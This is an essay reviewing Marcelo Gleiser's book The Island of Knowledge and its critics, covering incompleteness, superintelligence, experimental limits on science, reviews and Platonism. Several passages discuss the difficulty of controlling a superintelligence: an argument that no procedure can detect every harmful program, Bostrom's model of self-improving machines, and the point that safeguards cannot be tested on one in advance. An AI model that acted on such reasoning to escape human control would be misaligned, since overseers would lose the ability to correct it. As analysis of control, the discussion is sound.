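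Gödel's theorems leave even more room for superintelligence, since they do not show that people can prove more than a machine can. Chess shows that a machine can surpass people without being perfect. Nobody has worked out how a perfectly played game would end, but Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer write in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that by 2017 the program AlphaZero had taught itself, in nine hours, to play at a level no human will ever match.

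The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate answers. Gödel's theorems left open the possibility that nobody could ever prove or refute the conjecture from the usual axioms. But in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof produced by AI, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), so incompleteness was not the reason the conjecture had remained unproven.

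Turing's result may be more of a problem for people trying to control a superintelligence than for the machine. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If a harmless program is given an extra instruction to do something harmful once it finishes, the new program does harm only if the original eventually stops. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem. This rules out a test that works on every possible program, but engineers may still be able to build a particular machine in a way that lets them check it.

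### The limit that might not apply

A machine need not share the limits of the human brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's processor runs billions of cycles a second. Bostrom also compares how large each could be if its farthest parts had to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 120 meters per second, so a brain could be only 60 centimeters across. A computer whose signals traveled at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometers across.

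A superintelligent machine would still be finite and have limits, but they could lie far beyond ours. Gleiser's distinction between the unknown and the unknowable depends on what methods are available to us. If people built a machine that could answer a question too hard for any human, that machine would be a new method, and the answer would have been unknown rather than unknowable. In McGinn's view, consciousness is a mystery to human minds but perhaps not to better ones, so a superintelligence might be able to explain it.

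The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the human brain sets no such limit. He thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory, and that they can extend their memory with computers. If he is right, no machine will have ideas that we could not in principle understand. But a machine that did a century of human thinking in a week would still be far ahead of us.

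If Deutsch is wrong, people might have the machine's answers without understanding them. Kempes and Krakauer compare this to the arrival of aliens who already know everything scientists hope to discover. Learning what the aliens knew might take generations, so scientists would still have plenty to do. They add that chess has become more popular than ever since computers mastered it. This suggests that people could keep enjoying science, but it gives no reason to doubt that machines could overtake them at it.

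### Waiting for experiments

The argument from instruments is a better reason for skepticism. However fast a machine thinks, it has to learn about the physical world by measuring it. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect them until 2015, when they had a sensitive enough instrument. Even a more brilliant theorist in 1916 would have needed that instrument to detect them.

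Medicine has the same problem, because AI can speed up the search for a drug, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait to see what happens. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announces the start of a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

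A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which six are trials. If AI makes the other four years of work *k* times faster and leaves the trials as they are, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

10 / (6 + 4/*k*).

With *k* = 10, the factor is about 1.6. Even an infinitely fast machine would raise it only to about 1.7, and the drug would still take six years.

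But the calculation assumes that researchers keep running the same trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that chose better candidates would produce more successful drugs in the same time. It could also run many experiments at once and get more out of old data. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, took delays from trials into account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and still predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

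The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects that Amodei treats "intelligence" as a single thing when the word covers very different abilities. He argues that success in mathematics is not evidence of coming success in biology. This warning is reasonable, since biologists need experiments to check a theory of disease, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without them. AI may also still lack some scientific skills. Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* reports that an OpenAI agent solved 49 of 50 new problems set by specialists, but that researchers say machines still have no "taste" for which questions are worth asking.

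The need for experiments also affects how quickly a superintelligence could emerge. Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence *I* with the formula

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *O* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine and *R*, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the machine does most of the work itself, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, perhaps because each further gain takes larger and slower experiments, intelligence grows only at a steady rate.

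So the argument from instruments is a reason to doubt claims that a superintelligence would transform every science within days. But it doesn't show a limit to how intelligent a machine could become, and it is weakest where experiments are cheap and fast, as in software. A program can test changes to another program at computer speed, though training a large AI system still requires enough chips and electricity.

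### Machines that nobody understands

A superintelligence could be dangerous without being conscious. Gleiser tends to conflate the two. In 2015 he described the threat as "a conscious machine capable of feeling", and in *It Became Like a God* he wondered whether successful programs might become vain and try other tasks. Yet he says in the same essay that much of the fear of AI comes from treating computers as if they were human. Bostrom avoids this mistake by arguing that a machine that pursues a goal effectively could come into conflict with people without having feelings. Doubting that a computer can have experiences is therefore no reason to think it would be safe.

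Consciousness matters more for how we should treat such machines, and for what would be lost if they replaced us. Bostrom imagines a future full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

Gleiser also takes comfort from our ignorance, writing in *It Became Like a God* that "we are not even beginning to understand" what building such a machine would take. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, similarly says that not knowing what we mean by "intelligence" makes general AI harder to design. A summary of a 2015 essay by Gleiser on preserving brains after death says that reconstructing a brain's architecture in great detail would be "only part of the task".

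But evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn't Science Fiction* (2020) argues on these grounds that people will probably create such intelligence too, given enough time and effort. Trial and selection can produce a mind without a designer who knows how it works, but the task may not be easy, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals.

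Engineers already use a similar process. To train a neural network, they choose a measure of success and let a program adjust the network's internal settings, often billions of them, until the network scores well. They don't have to know what the final settings mean. Gleiser himself calls such programs black boxes and says that AlphaGo's strategies dumbfounded its makers. So people may not need to understand how minds work to build one.

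Gleiser's argument about measurement supports Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence would be hard to control. People learn which safeguards work by testing them, but nobody can test a safeguard on a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers can test safeguards on weaker machines and hope that the results carry over, just as physicists hope that their laws hold at energies they have never reached. When Gleiser retold Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl in 2014, he asked how the sparrows could learn to tame an owl without having one. If they wait until they have one, a single failed attempt may kill them.

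## How reviewers judged the book

Most reviewers liked *The Island of Knowledge*, and those who disagreed with it usually thought Gleiser had overstated a good case. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly praised its "thoughtful, accessible style" in April 2014, two months before publication. In June the astronomer John Gribbin called it excellent in the Wall Street Journal. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, another trade publication, dissented most clearly, finding the book overambitious and "more confusing than illuminating". On Goodreads, where readers post reviews, about 71 percent of some 900 ratings are four or five stars out of five.

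Several of the warmest reviewers had ties to Gleiser. Adam Frank admits that he is biased in KPBS's *Science Defines The Shores Of Our Ignorance* (2014). He ran a blog with Gleiser and later became his co-author. Charles Arrowsmith wrote his review for the organizers of an event where Gleiser was about to speak. Salvador Nogueira praised the book in *Marcelo Gleiser defende que avanço da ciência aumenta dúvidas* (2014), which appeared in Folha de S.Paulo, the Brazilian newspaper that published Gleiser's column.

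The bookseller Powell's lists further praise from the novelist Marilynne Robinson, the physicists Frank Wilczek and Seth Lloyd, and the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein. Publishers collect such endorsements to sell a book, so they are weak evidence of its quality. Excerpts from reviews also need care. Powell's quotes Physics Today calling Gleiser "a gifted writer", but in the original review Primack immediately adds that he noticed some inaccuracies. Powell's also quotes the Washington Post's reviewer, who found the discussions of cosmology and multiple universes "compelling", but the excerpt has several cuts.

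### Whether the limits are permanent

The historian Michael Saler, who reviewed the book for The Nation in August 2014, calls Gleiser "a brilliant expositor of difficult concepts". He is glad to see a physicist argue against scientific arrogance, since physicists tend to ignore philosophers who make the same points. But he thinks Gleiser preaches humility and then becomes as absolute about limits as he once was about final theories. Gleiser writes, for example, that some aspects of reality are "permanently beyond our reach", but elsewhere that "never" is a hard word to use in science.

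Those two remarks are easier to reconcile than Saler suggests. A longer quotation on Goodreads shows that the first comes from a passage about the quantum realm, and Gleiser could be sure of one barrier while doubting whether others will last. Two other remarks conflict more. Saler quotes Gleiser on "insurmountable barriers" to knowledge, but in the final chapter Gleiser calls it too simplistic to regard the limits as "insurmountable obstacles". A book club blogger in Mississauga, Ontario, who quotes the later passage, thinks Gleiser can't quite commit to his own conclusions.

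Gleiser answers in the same passage that limits are "triggers" that teach people something and tempt them to keep going. A limit can do this even if nobody ever overcomes it. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine. No engine has exceeded his limit, but physicists who studied it arrived at the second law of thermodynamics. The example shows why a limit might be useful, but not how Gleiser can be certain that one is permanent. His 2018 definition of unknowables, which makes them depend on the currently accepted laws of nature, is a better reply. If he had used it throughout the book, Saler would have had much less to object to.

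Gribbin reads the book in almost the opposite way, as a claim that "there are no limits to science". He means that research will never run out of questions. That can be true even if there are questions it can never answer, just as a list of the even numbers never ends but never includes an odd one.

Gribbin does disagree with Gleiser about the multiverse. He considers it a genuine scientific hypothesis because a past collision with another universe could have left a detectable ring-shaped mark. Gleiser expected the Planck satellite to settle by mid-2015 whether such a mark existed, but still called the multiverse untestable. Astronomers have found no convincing ring, but that doesn't refute the multiverse, since collisions may be rare or may never have happened near us. Gleiser adds that even a ring would show only that we have a neighboring universe. Gleiser's position seems stronger on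 this point.

In a February 2015 review, Primack doubts that anyone can predict a fundamental limit. He says a field of research typically speeds up, grows steadily for a while and then slows as researchers exhaust what they can reach. A discovery or technique from a related field often sets off another spurt. He uses this pattern to explain the exponential growth in the power of computers, the energy of particle accelerators and the reach of telescopes.

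But each spurt needs a new technique, and nothing guarantees one. The Large Hadron Collider's ring is 27 kilometers around. A collider's maximum energy is proportional to the size of its ring and the strength of its magnets, so with the same magnets, one a trillion times more energetic would need to be nearly three light years around. Primack himself thinks money may run out before scientists reach any natural limit, especially in fields with few practical uses. In 1993 the US Congress canceled a collider in Texas that would have been far more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider, after spending about $2 billion on it. Gleiser allows for this when he writes, in a passage quoted on Farnam Street, that machines depend on "our creativity and available resources".

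Primack accepts that Gleiser may be right about unification but says that in science "the optimists always win", because only people who think profound discoveries are possible will try to make them. Kepler's scheme of nested solids, for example, was wrong, but his faith in a hidden geometry kept him working on the planets until he found their true orbits. However, the alchemists were also optimists, and they never made gold. Primack's argument therefore justifies looking for a unified theory but not expecting to find one.

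He also corrects a figure. Gleiser had given one or two trillion years for the distant galaxies to disappear, not the 150 billion that Primack gives. A rough calculation supports Primack. If dark energy stays constant, distances between galaxies will grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 17 billion years or so, while the horizon stays about 17 billion light years away. (This horizon is the distance beyond which light emitted now will never reach us.) A galaxy that starts 5 million light years away will cross it after about

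17 × ln(17,000/5) ≈ 140 billion years.

Light that left the galaxy before it crossed the horizon will keep arriving, but it will grow fainter and its wavelength longer. After a trillion years the wavelength would be trillions of kilometers, too long for any conceivable instrument to detect. Gleiser's figure would therefore be more defensible if he meant the time by which every trace of the galaxies has gone, though his argument works with either number.

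### Truth and mathematics

Hossenfelder, who had found Gleiser's 2010 talk obvious, writes on Backreaction that she agrees with "pretty much everything" in the book. She complains, however, that Gleiser scolds other scientists for careless philosophy but is careless himself. He argues that the word "true" has little meaning if we can never know what is true, but later writes that the laws of nature aim at uncovering "behaviors that are true".

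Gleiser comes close to an answer in the passages on Farnam Street, where he writes that the version of reality people call true at one time will not remain true at another. He seems to use "true" to mean something like "in agreement with every measurement so far". That is an odd use of the word, for the same reason that it is odd to say reality changes whenever instruments improve.

The odder claim is that "true" means nothing where knowledge is impossible. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either odd or even, and one of those answers is true even though nobody will ever know which. Gleiser needs truths of this kind, because without them there would be nothing unknowable for us to be ignorant of.

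The dispute over mathematics is similar. Platonism is the view that mathematical objects exist independently of minds and that mathematicians discover them. Gleiser thinks that people invented mathematics to describe the patterns they find, and that it only ever approximates reality. According to Primack, he also regards symmetries in physics as devices for explaining what we measure, not as an imprint of nature. Frank quotes his remark that belief in a realm of mathematical truths waiting for us has "all the ingredients of a religious fantasy".

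Hossenfelder replies that we don't know Platonism to be false. No observation contradicts it, and perhaps none ever could, so whether it is true may itself be unknowable. She objects that Gleiser has claimed to know something that, by his own standards, he can't know. She isn't defending Platonism, and happily leaves the question to Max Tegmark, a physicist who thinks the universe is a mathematical structure.

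Gleiser could concede this without weakening his argument much. He calls the multiverse untestable, not false, and could say the same of Platonism. In Frank's account, Gleiser mainly worries that physicists have turned a metaphysical belief into the goal of their research, and that worry would be reasonable even if the belief were true.

Gleiser's comparison of Platonism with religion is harder to defend. A reviewer on LibraryThing says he fails to distinguish the abstract from the supernatural. People who believe in ghosts think ghosts do things, whereas a Platonist doesn't think the number seven does anything. Filipe França, a Brazilian reader on Goodreads who often shares Gleiser's opinions, finds the chapter on whether mathematics was invented misleading because its arguments do not fully address its opening question.

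Something can involve both invention and discovery. People invented the rules of chess, but nobody decided whether White can always force a win. Gleiser could say that mathematicians choose their axioms and then discover what follows from them. But this would affect what he can conclude from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. For a Platonist, a statement that the axioms leave undecided is still true or false, so there may be facts we can never know. If people invent mathematics, at least some undecided statements may be neither true nor false until mathematicians adopt a new axiom, so there would be no hidden fact to know.

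### Whether the history serves the argument

Gribbin thought the chapters on cosmology were good and those on quantum physics excellent. Other readers struggled with these chapters. Amy Wray, a graduate student in conservation biology, reviewed the book for The Key Reporter, the magazine of the Phi Beta Kappa honor society. She liked it and thought the last chapter could stand alone as an essay, but she found the pace slow at times and noticed that the middle chapters don't always contribute to the argument. One LibraryThing reader would have skipped the entire second part.

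On Goodreads, Nilesh Jasani goes further, writing that the book's purpose and content "have nothing in common" and that almost nobody believes the view it attacks. He is wrong about the second point. Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, and he gave up that hope only in 2002, partly because of Gödel. Gleiser had once shared the hope too. Jasani's first point is stronger, since so much of the book is history that other popular books also tell. The history does show confident people being surprised again and again, but a few well-chosen cases would have shown that.

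Hossenfelder compares the book with *Impossibility*, an earlier book on the limits of science by the cosmologist John Barrow. Barrow covers more, including economic and biological limits, time travel, complexity and the possible future of science. She still finds Gleiser's book the better read, because Barrow crams in too many topics and Gleiser makes his points better by leaving things out. Because Gleiser is selective, he deals less fully than Barrow with the economic limits that worry Primack.

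Saler has a different objection to the history, which concerns the age of the rift between scientists and humanists. Gleiser traces both the rift and the dream of complete knowledge back to ancient Greece. Saler agrees about the dream but dates the rift to the early nineteenth century, when specialized "scientists" began to replace natural philosophers. He thinks that because the rift is fairly recent, books like Gleiser's have a good chance of helping to close it. Gleiser doesn't want to close it by merging the two sides. In *Dos elétrons ao amor*, Gleiser (2014) rejected the biologist Edward O. Wilson's proposal for unifying knowledge, arguing that knowledge keeps changing and that not knowing is enriching.

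### The chapters on mind

Few reviewers paid much attention to what Gleiser says about minds and machines. Primack does not discuss it. Saler includes "computers and consciousness" at the end of a list of topics, and Hossenfelder mentions artificial intelligence in part of a sentence. The Kirkus reviewer says only that the book ends with information theory. Nogueira writes a short paragraph on the mind but does not mention AI.

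Reviewers had little reason to say more about thinking machines, since only one chapter has them in its title and the publisher's description, reproduced by Powell's, does not mention them. In the unedited review he posted online, Gribbin judged the part on mind and matter the weakest, though only by comparison with the rest. Dartmouth's *Gleiser’s ‘The Island of Knowledge’ (The Wall Street Journal)* quotes the newspaper's version, in which he calls these chapters "some speculations".

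Arrowsmith, one of the few reviewers to take up the details, repeats a mistake when he quotes Gleiser as writing that mathematics "is not complete, it is not consistent, and it is not decidable". Gödel and Turing did not show that mathematics is inconsistent. An inconsistent system cannot be incomplete, because anything follows from a contradiction and the system therefore proves every statement. Saler correctly writes that mathematics cannot be both consistent and complete.

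Arrowsmith also wonders whether a failure to simulate the brain would point to a soul. Gleiser argues against souls in a passage that Joseph Schrock quotes on Goodreads. He says a soul would have to exchange energy with matter to move a body, so it would be at least partly material and leave a detectable trace. But his own argument about instruments implies that nobody could detect an exchange smaller than the error bars, so a soul remains possible, although this is no evidence that one exists.

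Schrock, who is religious, thinks that the limits of science should rule out atheism. Gleiser, who calls himself an agnostic, later moved closer to this view. He told Scientific American in 2019 that atheism is inconsistent with the scientific method because it asserts that something does not exist.

Schrock is also sure that computers will never think, and the LibraryThing reviewer attributes much the same view to Gleiser. But Gleiser may never have held that view. In a sentence that Schrock quotes on Goodreads, Gleiser writes only that whether thinking machines are feasible depends on how the brain works and on the nature of the mind. He also left the question open in his 2017 lectures.
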